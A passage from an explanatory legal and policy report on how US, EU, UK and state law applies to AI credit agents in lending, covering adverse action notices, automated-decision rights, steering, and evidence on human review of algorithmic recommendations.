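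In mortgage servicing, such a mistake can also violate Regulation X, a federal rule. It requires a company to acknowledge an application for help with repayments within five days and evaluate a complete one within thirty, National Mortgage Professional reports. If an AI system sends the application to the wrong queue, the company remains responsible, and a person who finds the error after the deadline generally can't undo the violation.

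There is little public evidence of how large these influences are in working systems, but they show that an agent can influence a decision even when an engine makes it. ECOA covers more than the decision itself, so a lender can face liability for how its agent gathers facts or presents products, even if the engine treats every form identically.

### Steering and the CFPB's withdrawn circular

Steering means directing a customer towards a product because the choice benefits the company. A lender that steers people because of race or another prohibited basis commits disparate treatment under ECOA. Steering for profit may violate a different law, the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which bans abusive practices.

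The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) covers comparison-shopping tools, including chatbots, and lead generators, which sell information about likely borrowers to lenders. The CFPB concluded that an operator could break the law by favoring a product because of what the operator would earn from it.

A company acts abusively if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on it to act in her interests. The CFPB reasoned that such reliance could arise from what a tool does, such as matching people with products using information they provide, or from how the operator describes it, such as promising the "best" or "right" offers. If the operator then pushed a more expensive loan because a lender paid more for the customer, it could be exploiting that reliance. The circular also covered operators that favored their own products, but not advertisements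 clearly separate from the comparison.

An agent that selects among many outside investors' loans resembles these tools fairly closely. An agent that offers only its own lender's loans is less like them, since most borrowers would expect it to promote those loans. But if it tells a caller "I'll find the right loan for you", it may invite the kind of reliance the CFPB described.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, including its 2023 policy statement on abusive practices. According to Forvis Mazars' *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, & Advisory Opinions*, the agency intended to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. The ban on abusive practices remains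 in force because it is in the statute. But lenders no longer have the agency's explanation of how the ban applies to a chatbot, and borrowers have less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce it.

### What scripts, narrow ranges and logs can fix

Defenders of the split can concede that the agent influences decisions but argue that a lender can control that influence. A script can require the agent to ask every applicant the same questions, including the one about other income. This works well if ordinary software enforces the script, for example by blocking submission until the borrower has answered each question, but less well if the script is only an instruction to the model. When Agarwal and colleagues told their models to ignore the racial makeup of a neighborhood, the instruction did not reliably reduce the unequal treatment they had found. Those models were much smaller than the best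 available in 2026, but a lender would still need to test whether its own agent follows such instructions.

Narrow price ranges limit the harm from bargaining, and a fixed price removes it. The lender can also have the engine identify every product the borrower qualifies for and set the order in which the agent presents them. That would make the order consistent and leave a record of it, but the lender could still steer borrowers by programming the engine to put its most profitable loans first.

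Lenders can address data-entry errors by logging each extraction. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* reports that TRUE, a company that has published a guide to AI governance for lenders, recommends keeping evidence of where a value came from, how the lender validated it, whether anyone changed it and how it entered the lender's records. In the delivery driver's case, the log would keep his words beside the $3,600, so a reviewer could spot the error. Fannie Mae's April letter does not require this much detail, but such records would make it easier for a lender to answer Fannie Mae's questions. They can also help a borrower who sues, because a court may order the lender to hand over prompts, model versions and review histories.

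Sampling transcripts is meant to catch what the other controls miss, but it can miss faults too. If a fault affects 100 calls in a month and staff review a random 1% of all calls, there is a 37% chance that they review none of the faulty ones. Software could search every transcript for known faults, but many differences in treatment don't show up in a single call. An agent that suggests a smaller loan to one refused applicant and says nothing to another may sound polite and accurate both times. The lender would have to compare many similar borrowers to find the pattern, including callers who gave up before completing the form, for whom the engine has no record.

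## The view that an AI must not decide alone

Some people think the law should not let software refuse a borrower before a person has considered her case, which can happen even if the lender scripts its agent, fixes its prices and reads its transcripts. It matters little to them whether a language model or a decision engine produced the refusal. They argue that a borrower may have circumstances that no form anticipates, and that she should be able to explain them to someone with the power to change the result. They also worry that a faulty system can repeat one mistake across thousands of applicants who never learn that it affected others.

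International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) applies this argument to people with sparse credit histories. AI models that use data from outside the credit file may assess these applicants better than older scores do. But the models can also be wrong, so applicants need to see why they were rejected and be able to challenge the decision.

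People who hold this view disagree about what the human should do. Some want a person to make every decision, or at least every refusal. Others would let software decide as long as the borrower can ask a person to reconsider. European law starts with a ban on fully automated decisions but mostly takes the second, more lenient approach.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) ruled that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a lender can violate it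 even if the borrower never objects.

The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The scope of the contract exception is disputed, since a lender could nearly always have an employee decide instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would allow the exception to apply even when a human could have made the decision.

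Article 22 does not distinguish between a language model and a decision engine, so a lender can't avoid the ban by having an agent talk to applicants while a fixed engine decides. If a European lender divided the work as Better.com does between Betsy and Tinman, and no employee took part in a refusal, the refusal would still be solely automated.

Conversation creates a further problem under Article 22. An automated decision may not rest on special categories of data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, except in narrow cases. A paper form can omit these subjects, but a borrower may raise them in conversation. If she explains a missed payment by describing her cancer treatment, she has put health data into the text the agent works from. If the agent then records her income as unstable because of the illness, the lender may have broken this rule, even though it never asked about her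 health.

### When a recommendation is already a decision

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The CJEU addressed a similar arrangement on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates credit scores. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22.

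A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to lend.

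The CJEU rejected that argument and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation of creditworthiness. The score affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

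The Court was concerned that borrowers would lose protection if the score were treated as a preparatory step and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the borrower no explanation of how it calculated the score, and the bank couldn't provide one because it generally didn't have the information.

Suppose an agent interviews an applicant and marks her "decline recommended", and an employee makes the formal decision. If employees refuse nearly everyone with that mark, the agent's recommendation is probably the decision under the Court's reasoning, even if the lender's procedures call it something else. If employees often study the payslips and lend anyway, it is harder to argue that the agent made the decision. The Court did not say how often employees must follow a recommendation for it to count as the decision. Employees might also agree often because the recommendations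 are good, so a lender would do better to keep evidence of what its employees examined than to rely on a count of how often they disagreed.

Extending the ruling to a lender's own agent requires further argument, because SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender. A lender that runs its own agent can't claim that another company holds the information, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. But if a software supplier runs the agent and sends the lender only a recommendation, the arrangement is much closer to SCHUFA's. The supplier could then be making automated decisions of its own, which would need to meet one of Article 22's exceptions.

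### What a lender must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows what a borrower can demand after such a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that showed very good credit. The company said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

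The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every computational step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

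A lender using a decision engine can often produce such an explanation by changing one entry in the application and running it again. The lender might find that the engine would have approved the loan if the borrower had earned €200 more a month. A lender can try the same with a language model, but the model's answers to the same application vary, so one rerun would not show that the €200 made the difference.

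Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company claiming this protection must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. It ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information containing trade secrets.

The explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision, but some researchers doubt that it can. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on recent research, describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular methods of explaining AI cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. Few people would also pursue a loan refusal for as long as CK pursued her case. An Austrian court found in her favor in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment in February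 2025.

### The new rules on consumer credit and AI

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) gives EU borrowers a more specific right to human intervention. The directive has applied since November 20, 2026, through national implementing laws, and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can request human intervention. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

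This right is broader than Article 22 because it omits the word "solely", so it still applies when an employee signs the refusal. An agent that turns a delivery driver's description of his earnings into a monthly figure is processing personal data automatically, and if the lender uses that figure to assess him, he should be able to ask for a human review. A lender that rejects an application must also tell the borrower promptly and, where relevant, disclose that the assessment used automated processing.

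The EU's AI Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems must meet requirements including those on data quality, records and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed that date for credit assessment and other uses, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as December 2, 2027.

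Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. But the Act doesn't require a person to approve each loan. It also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which might cover an agent that only files a borrower's documents. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes evaluating their economic situation. An agent that judges whether a borrower's overtime is reliable income would have difficulty qualifying.

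One of the 2026 amendments may help lenders test their agents for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. A lender can hardly tell whether its agent treats ethnic groups differently if it is not allowed to know borrowers' ethnicity.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22, and it no longer has the EU's general ban on significant decisions made by software alone. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a lender may generally automate such decisions fully, though tighter limits remain for those that use special categories of data. The law protects the borrower mainly after the decision, by requiring the lender to tell her about it and let her make representations,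 obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee's token approval should not be enough to avoid these duties.

### What American advocates want

No US federal law gives a rejected credit applicant a general right to have a person reconsider. ECOA entitles her to the reasons, and the FCRA lets her dispute errors in her credit report, but a lender that has given accurate reasons can refuse to discuss them. American consumer groups mostly want automated decisions to be easier to explain and challenge, and are less concerned with putting a human in charge of each one.

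Better Markets, the advocacy group that criticized the OCC's November framework, published a broader report the same month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS, the report called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models. Phillip Basil of Better Markets also complained that the OCC's framework omits the basic supervisory principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks.

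Better Markets had set out its position in more detail in August, in its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026). It argued that before using a system, a lender should have to show that the system can produce specific, accurate and individual reasons, so that the borrower doesn't have to prove afterwards that it can't. If a model is too opaque for this, the lender should not use it to make the decision. Consumers should be told in plain language when AI has played a material part, and should have a workable way to contest errors.

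Better Markets also wants lenders to keep the inputs, model versions and records needed to reconstruct any individual decision, and to name a person who is accountable for the system. To support its case for audits, it cites the online lender Upstart. An independent monitor found a statistically and practically significant gap in approval rates for Black applicants, and Upstart chose not to adopt a less discriminatory model that was available. No single applicant could have discovered the gap by asking a person to reconsider her refusal. Audits and individual appeals therefore catch different faults, and a lender that handles appeals perfectly could still have a discriminatory model.

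The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, asked Congress in August for similar rights. It wants consumers to know when a lender used an AI model for an adverse action, to receive the specific reasons, and to have a right to dispute the result. It also wants lenders to assess their models routinely to ensure the outputs are accurate, unbiased and "replicable". A decision engine can usually meet that last demand easily, but a language model that makes the decision itself might not meet it unless the lender tightly controls its settings and tests it repeatedly.

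### Colorado and California

Colorado comes closest among the American states to a general right of human review, but its law, SB 26-189, is not due to take effect until January 1, 2027. It became law on May 14, 2026, replacing a broad AI act that the state had passed in 2024, postponed and then repealed. A legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The start also depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

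The new law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers, including decisions on access to "a financial or lending service" (quoted in RMAI's *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law*). The outputs covered include recommendations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), so an agent could fall within the law without making the final decision. Skadden explains that an "adverse outcome" can be a materially worse price or other term, so an agent that negotiates a rate could trigger the law even when the borrower gets the loan.

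Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists the duties this creates. A business must give notice before it uses the technology, keep records for three years and explain an adverse outcome in plain language. Consumers can correct wrong data and obtain "meaningful human review". The legislature dropped the 2024 act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Critics think the required explanation is too limited. Samayoa (2026) argued in *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it* that describing the AI's role is not the same as explaining its reasoning.

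The 2024 act exempted banks from several of its provisions, according to *Developments in AI* (2026). Those exemptions ended with the act, so any protection for banks must now come from the new statute.

California's rules cover less of consumer lending than their wording suggests. In 2025, the state's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including whether to provide a loan. Businesses already using such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. Consumers will have a right to notice and information about the system, and in many cases a right to opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

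These regulations rest on California's consumer privacy act, which exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Most of what a lender learns from a loan applicant falls under that federal law. The privacy act also exempts much of the activity that the FCRA regulates. For a lender, the regulations therefore mostly cover information about people who haven't sought a loan, such as website visitors the lender might target with advertising.

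The different thresholds matter most when an agent recommends a refusal and an employee approves it after a brief look:

| Rule | Does it cover this refusal? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if employees draw strongly on the agent's recommendations |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, because automated processing was involved in the assessment |
| UK law since February 2026 | Yes, if the employee's part was not meaningful |
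| Colorado, from January 2027 if not delayed | Yes, if the agent materially influenced the decision |
| California, from January 2027 | Usually no, because federal financial privacy law covers the applicant's data |

### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

All these rules assume that a human reviewer can recognize a bad automated decision. Experiments give fairly strong reasons to doubt this when the reviewer sees little more than the file and the system's recommendation.

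Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested human oversight of AI for the European Commission's research service. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals from Italy and Germany made simulated lending and hiring decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system built to be fair and others from an ordinary system that discriminated. The participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, the participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness.

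In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen reported a related weakness. They asked people recruited online to make predictions about loans and criminal defendants with help from an algorithm. The participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. They also failed to rely on the algorithm more when it performed well and less when it performed badly, as a useful reviewer would have to.

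An algorithm can also change what reviewers are trying to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions, some about government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk assessment made participants deciding on loans more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. They could still disagree with the algorithm, but it had shifted their attention from the loan's benefits to the risk of default.

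These were simulations, and most of Green and Chen's participants had presumably never handled a real loan application. An experienced loan officer might do better, although the bankers in the European study had relevant experience and didn't correct the biased system either. An employee with a queue of several hundred recommendations would also have less time for each one than most participants in an experiment.

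None of the three experiments tested a reviewer who talks to the borrower after a refusal. The results could be quite different, because the borrower can supply facts that the engine never received, such as the weekend earnings in the earlier example. An employee who checked only that borrower's form would find the refusal correct, but one who spoke to her could learn about the extra income and approve the loan. Human review is therefore likely to be more useful when the reviewer hears from the borrower than when the reviewer only checks the engine's decision, and the Consumer Credit Directive has the advantage of letting borrowers state their case.

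The reviewer also needs to know what to look for. If the lender shows her the agent's transcript, the original words behind each figure and the rule the application failed, she can check them against what the borrower says. With only a recommendation and a risk score, she will probably do what the participants in the experiments did.

### The industry's objections

Lenders object that human review is slow and expensive. If a lender refused 10,000 applications a month and an employee spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, the work of about 17 full-time staff. That could cancel much of the saving from automation, and borrowers would bear some of the cost through higher rates. If the lender reviewed only the refusals that borrowers challenged, and they challenged 5%, the reviews would take 125 hours, less than one full-time job.

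Reviewing refusals only when borrowers ask is cheaper, but the borrowers who ask may not be the ones with the best grounds. Better Markets points out that those least able to cope with an unexplained refusal are also the least likely to have the resources to contest it. A lender could compensate by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals and calling those borrowers back.

The objection about human bias is harder to answer. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners roughly at random. This let them compare the profits on borrowers whom the examiners had only just accepted. They found bias against immigrants and older applicants, whose loans would have earned more in the long run than the examiners' decisions implied. The company judged examiners on short-term results.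 A rule based on machine-learning predictions of long-run profit could have increased profits and eliminated the bias.

That finding counts against sending every case back to human judgment, but it also shows that the goals a lender sets for its decision-makers matter a great deal. A model trained on the same short-term results could have learned the same bias. FinRegLab similarly expects better machine-learning models to reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay them, though it accepts that the models need new forms of governance and validation. Its argument concerns predictive models whose accuracy a lender can measure, so it doesn't automatically apply to a language model that judges borrowers during a conversation.

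The banking trade association ABA and allied groups also argue that banks have used AI responsibly for decades and can manage these risks without separate rules in each state. They want any new general federal law on AI to override state requirements. The National Consumer Law Center urges Congress to reject such preemption, along with legal safe harbors for firms that use AI, because it would shift the burden of misconduct to the people harmed. For a borrower in Colorado, preemption could remove the right to human review without replacing it with a federal one.

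## When a conversation becomes an application, a counteroffer or a denial

A borrower who is refused credit in the United States has no general federal right to human review, so her main protection is the notice that Regulation B requires. The lender owes that notice only after certain events, such as refusing an application or making a counteroffer (an offer of credit in a different amount or on other terms) that she doesn't accept. These events are easy to spot with paper forms. In a conversation, a borrower can ask about rates, describe her finances and be told she has little chance of approval, without her or anyone at the lender realizing that the lender has refused her credit.

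The rules on applications and notices are older than AI credit agents. The CFPB did not amend them in its final rule of April 2026, but it rewrote the ban on discouragement, which covers some of what an agent might tell people before they apply.

### How an inquiry becomes an application

Regulation B defines an application as an oral or written request for credit made in accordance with the lender's procedures. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.2* explains that "procedures" include what a lender actually does as well as its stated policy. If a lender's policy requires a written form but its staff also decide on oral requests, the lender accepts oral applications. By the same logic, a lender that says on its website that "chat is for information only" takes applications by chat if its agent approves or refuses people there.

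A consumer who only asks about credit has made an inquiry, which requires no notice. The inquiry becomes an application if the lender evaluates information about her, decides to decline and tells her so. Because the test depends on the lender's response rather than the consumer's words, a caller who insists she is "just looking" can still receive a denial. In one of the CFPB's examples, a man gives his income and asks whether he qualifies for a loan to buy vacant land. He has made only an inquiry, because the employee describes the general lending policies, explains that he would need to look at all the man's qualifications, and offers to send a form.

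In a prequalification, a consumer asks whether she would be likely to qualify for credit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender may evaluate her information and tell her what amount and rate she could get, while explaining how to apply and what it will analyze, and still treat the request as an inquiry. But if it tells her that it would not approve a mortgage because of her past bankruptcy, the inquiry has become an application, and the lender has denied it. Nobody can know at the start of a conversation whether the lender will owe a notice, because that depends on what the agent replies.

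A request for preapproval is an application if the lender's program involves a comprehensive analysis of the borrower's creditworthiness and a written commitment to lend up to a stated amount for a set period. If the program doesn't offer written commitments, the request counts as a prequalification. The letters that Tavant's agent MAYA generates could be either preapprovals or prequalifications, depending on whether they commit a lender to anything.

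These rules expose a weakness in having an agent talk to borrowers while a decision engine makes the credit decisions, because the engine's reason codes trigger and fill in the notice. Suppose the agent learns of a caller's bankruptcy and tells her the lender won't approve her, and she hangs up. The lender has denied an application, but the engine never ran, so nothing in the lender's system will send the notice. The lender could restrict the agent to the kind of answer the employee gave about the vacant land. It could also send every request that includes personal details to the engine before the agent comments on the borrower's chances.

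### When the borrower stops halfway

An application is complete when the lender has all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that type of credit, as America's Credit Unions' *Inquiries, Applications & Regulation B* explains. Many conversations will end before that point because the borrower runs out of time or can't find a payslip. The lender must use reasonable diligence to collect the missing information.

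If the borrower could supply the missing information, the lender has 30 days to either refuse the application as incomplete, if it has too little data to decide, or write to her for the information. The letter must list what the lender needs, set a reasonable deadline and warn that the lender will stop considering her request if she misses it. The agent may ask for the information in the conversation, but if she doesn't provide it, the lender must follow up in writing. If the lender had enough data to decide and refused her on that basis, it can't give incompleteness as its reason.

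A lender may therefore owe a borrower a notice even if she abandons the chat. If she had only made an inquiry, it owes her none. If she had begun an application, her silence doesn't withdraw it, because the exemption for withdrawn applications generally requires her to withdraw expressly. This could tempt a lender to have its agent ask discouraged borrowers, "Shall I close this request for you?" A borrower who says yes before the lender has decided may lose her right to a notice, but she keeps it if the lender has already refused her. In *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Collazo (2021), an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, advises lenders not to record an application as withdrawn when they had enough information to decide and denied it.

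### Adverse action and its deadlines

Adverse action includes refusing to grant credit in substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant requested, unless the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant uses or expressly accepts the credit offered. For existing customers, adverse action includes closing an account or changing its terms unfavorably, unless the change affects all or substantially all accounts of that class. Closing an account that is currently in default is not adverse action.

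The deadlines depend on what happened:

| Event | When the lender must notify the applicant |
|---|---|
| It receives a completed application | Within 30 days, whether it approves, refuses or makes a counteroffer |
| It refuses an incomplete application | Within 30 days of the refusal |
| It takes adverse action on an existing account | Within 30 days of that action |
| It makes a counteroffer and the applicant doesn't accept | Within 90 days of telling her about the counteroffer |

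A notice of adverse action on consumer credit must be in writing. It must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. A voice agent's spoken explanation of a refusal doesn't meet this duty unless the lender received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year. When a lender refuses a telephone application, it must ask for the applicant's name and address so that it can send the notice. If she declines to give them, it has no further duty to notify her. The CFPB doesn't say what a lender must do if the caller hangs up before anyone asks, so a careful lender would have its agent collect contact details before it discusses her chances of approval.

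Agents run by brokers and comparison services may send one application to several lenders. If the borrower accepts credit from one of them, the others need not notify her, so a borrower who accepts an expensive loan may never learn why cheaper lenders turned her down. If she accepts none, each lender that took adverse action must notify her, directly or through the broker.

### Why a bargained price can go unexplained

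The exception for accepted counteroffers matters when an agent can negotiate. Suppose two people with identical finances each ask for $10,000 over five years at 12%, and the agent offers both 18%. One accepts, while the other objects and then accepts 14%. Neither has suffered adverse action, so ECOA doesn't entitle them to a statement of reasons. The first borrower will pay about $1,890 more over the five years than she would have at the 12% she requested.

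If the agent had treated the first borrower worse because of her sex, the lender would still be liable for discrimination. But she would have no document to make her suspicious and wouldn't know that the second borrower existed.

The exception was probably less important when lenders made counteroffers by mail. A lender that sends a counteroffer and an adverse action notice together within 30 days doesn't have to send a second notice if the applicant turns the offer down. An applicant who gets both together can read the lender's reasons while she decides. An agent can make a counteroffer and get an applicant's acceptance within a minute, before any letter could reach her. A lender could fix this by showing the reasons in the chat alongside the offer, but Regulation B doesn't require it to.

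An agent can also avoid making a counteroffer. An adviser on BankersOnline, a compliance website for bankers, considered a bank that processed every credit card application as a request for a $5,000 limit and then approved some people for $2,000. The bank hadn't asked applicants what limit they wanted, so the adviser concluded that the $2,000 was simply its offer. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that names an amount and rate before the borrower does. If she then declines, the lender arguably hasn't refused her anything.

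### What the FCRA's pricing notice adds

The FCRA fills part of this gap. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *An Overview of the Risk-Based Pricing Implementing Regulations* explains that a lender generally owes an applicant no adverse action notice if it offers her credit on worse terms instead of rejecting her. In 2003, Congress added a separate duty to send a risk-based pricing notice, and the Federal Reserve Board and FTC (2009) issued the rules to carry it out. A lender owes this notice if, based at least partly on a consumer report, it grants credit on terms materially worse than the best terms it gives a substantial proportion of its customers.

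To decide who must get a risk-based pricing notice, lenders can compare customers' terms directly or use a shortcut. The CFPB's *§ 1022.72 General requirements for risk-based pricing notices* gives the example of a card issuer that finds about 40% of its customers have credit scores of 720 or more. The issuer can comply by sending the notice to everyone who scores below 720. A lender with four price tiers of 8%, 10%, 12% and 14% can notify everyone who doesn't get 8%.

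The CFPB's *§ 1022.73 Content, form, and timing of risk-based pricing notices* requires the notice to state that a consumer report affected the borrower's terms and that people with better credit histories may get better terms. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. For an ordinary installment loan, the lender must give the notice after communicating the approval and before the borrower becomes bound. The notice can be oral, so an agent could read it aloud.

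The notice helps a borrower find errors in her credit file, but it was not designed to explain a negotiation. If the lender's report-based price was 15% and the agent persuaded her to accept 18%, the notice would attribute her terms to her credit history and omit the bargaining. Under the score-based shortcut, a borrower with a score of 760 who negotiated badly would get no notice. A borrower whose lender didn't use a consumer report wouldn't get one either.

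The CFPB's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions* lets a lender skip the pricing notice if it tells each applicant her credit score and how it compares with other people's. That disclosure doesn't tell her that her terms are worse than other customers'. The lender also owes no notice if she applies for specific terms and gets them, unless it set those terms using a consumer report obtained after she asked for credit. An agent that coaxed a borrower into requesting an 18% rate before the lender had checked her credit might therefore spare the lender the notice.

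### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a woman opens a chat with an online lender's AI agent and asks for a personal loan of $15,000 at 12%. The agent asks about her income and rent and, with her consent, obtains her credit report. It then says she would "probably not qualify" but offers her $10,000 at 18%.

Her opening request might already be an application if the lender normally decides on requests made by chat. If the lender normally requires a form, her request is still an inquiry. The agent's questions and the credit check don't change that, because a lender may evaluate a consumer's information to prequalify them.

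The phrase "probably not qualify" is the hardest part to classify, but on these facts it looks more like a denial than a forecast. The agent had already looked at her income, rent and credit report when it made the remark. The lender could argue that "probably" makes it a forecast and that she remained free to apply. But the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lets a lender describe adverse action in any words it likes, so the lack of a formal refusal doesn't settle the matter. The lender would be wise to treat the remark as a denial. If the agent had said the same thing before it had any information about her to evaluate, the remark would not have been a denial under this test.

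The $10,000 offer further weakens the lender's argument. If she can accept it on the spot, it is a counteroffer, which a lender makes in place of the credit an applicant requested. If the agent meant only that she could apply for $10,000 and might get it, she has no counteroffer to accept. The earlier remark would then be a denial on its own, and the lender would owe her notice within 30 days.

Assuming that the offer was real and that her credit report affected both the refusal and the rate, the notices depend on what she does next:

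| Her response | Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts $10,000 at 18% | No adverse action notice, and no reasons | A risk-based pricing notice if 18% is materially worse than the lender's best widely available terms and no exception applies |
| She refuses | A written adverse action notice within 90 days of the counteroffer | An adverse action notice |
| She closes the chat without answering | The same as if she had refused | The same as if she had refused |
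| She leaves after "probably not qualify", before the offer | A written adverse action notice within 30 days | An adverse action notice |

As the FTC describes the division in the last column, a lender that denies credit based on a consumer report must give an adverse action notice, while one that grants credit on worse terms must give a pricing notice. A borrower who accepts the more expensive loan therefore learns the least about why she didn't get the one she asked for.

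The lender's software has to recognize all four outcomes to send the right notice. An acceptance is easy to detect and needs the least follow-up. A borrower who leaves just after a vague but negative remark is harder to detect, and a lender that looks only at completed forms would miss her.

### Discouragement before and after the 2026 rule

The notice rules protect people who have applied, while the ban on discouragement also protects people who might have applied if not for something the lender told them. The Federal Reserve adopted the ban in 1975, reasoning that a lender could otherwise discriminate by putting people off before they applied.

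Until July 2026, Regulation B barred lenders from telling applicants or prospective applicants anything that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying. The commentary extended the ban to "acts or practices", and federal agencies used it against lenders that avoided minority neighborhoods when they advertised or opened branches.

ECOA protects an "applicant", so it was open to dispute whether the regulation could protect people who hadn't applied. In *CFPB v. Townstone Financial* (2024), the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court held that it could. According to the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the court found the ban consistent with the statute's text and cited the agency's broad power to make rules that prevent evasion.

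The CFPB then relied on the same power to narrow the ban. The new version took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender now violates it only if all of the following are true:

- The lender makes a statement in spoken or written words, or in images.
- It directs the statement at applicants or prospective applicants.
- The statement would cause a reasonable person to believe that the lender would refuse her, or give her worse terms, because of a prohibited characteristic.
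- The lender "knows or should know" that it would have this effect.

The CFPB's examples of prohibited statements include telling an applicant who mentions being retired not to bother applying. Its examples of permitted statements include support for local law enforcement and advice to check a neighborhood's crime statistics before buying a home there. Some commenters objected that the permitted examples closely resembled a mortgage lender's statements in an earlier enforcement case, and that the new rule contradicted the appeals court's ruling in that case. The CFPB replied that the court had confirmed its authority over the ban and that it was exercising that authority. This reply is fairly strong on the question of the agency's power, because a ruling that it may protect prospective applicants doesn't obviously require it to protect them as fully as before.

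The narrower ban may not last. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that this was the second such suit. The plaintiffs also challenge the removal of the effects test.

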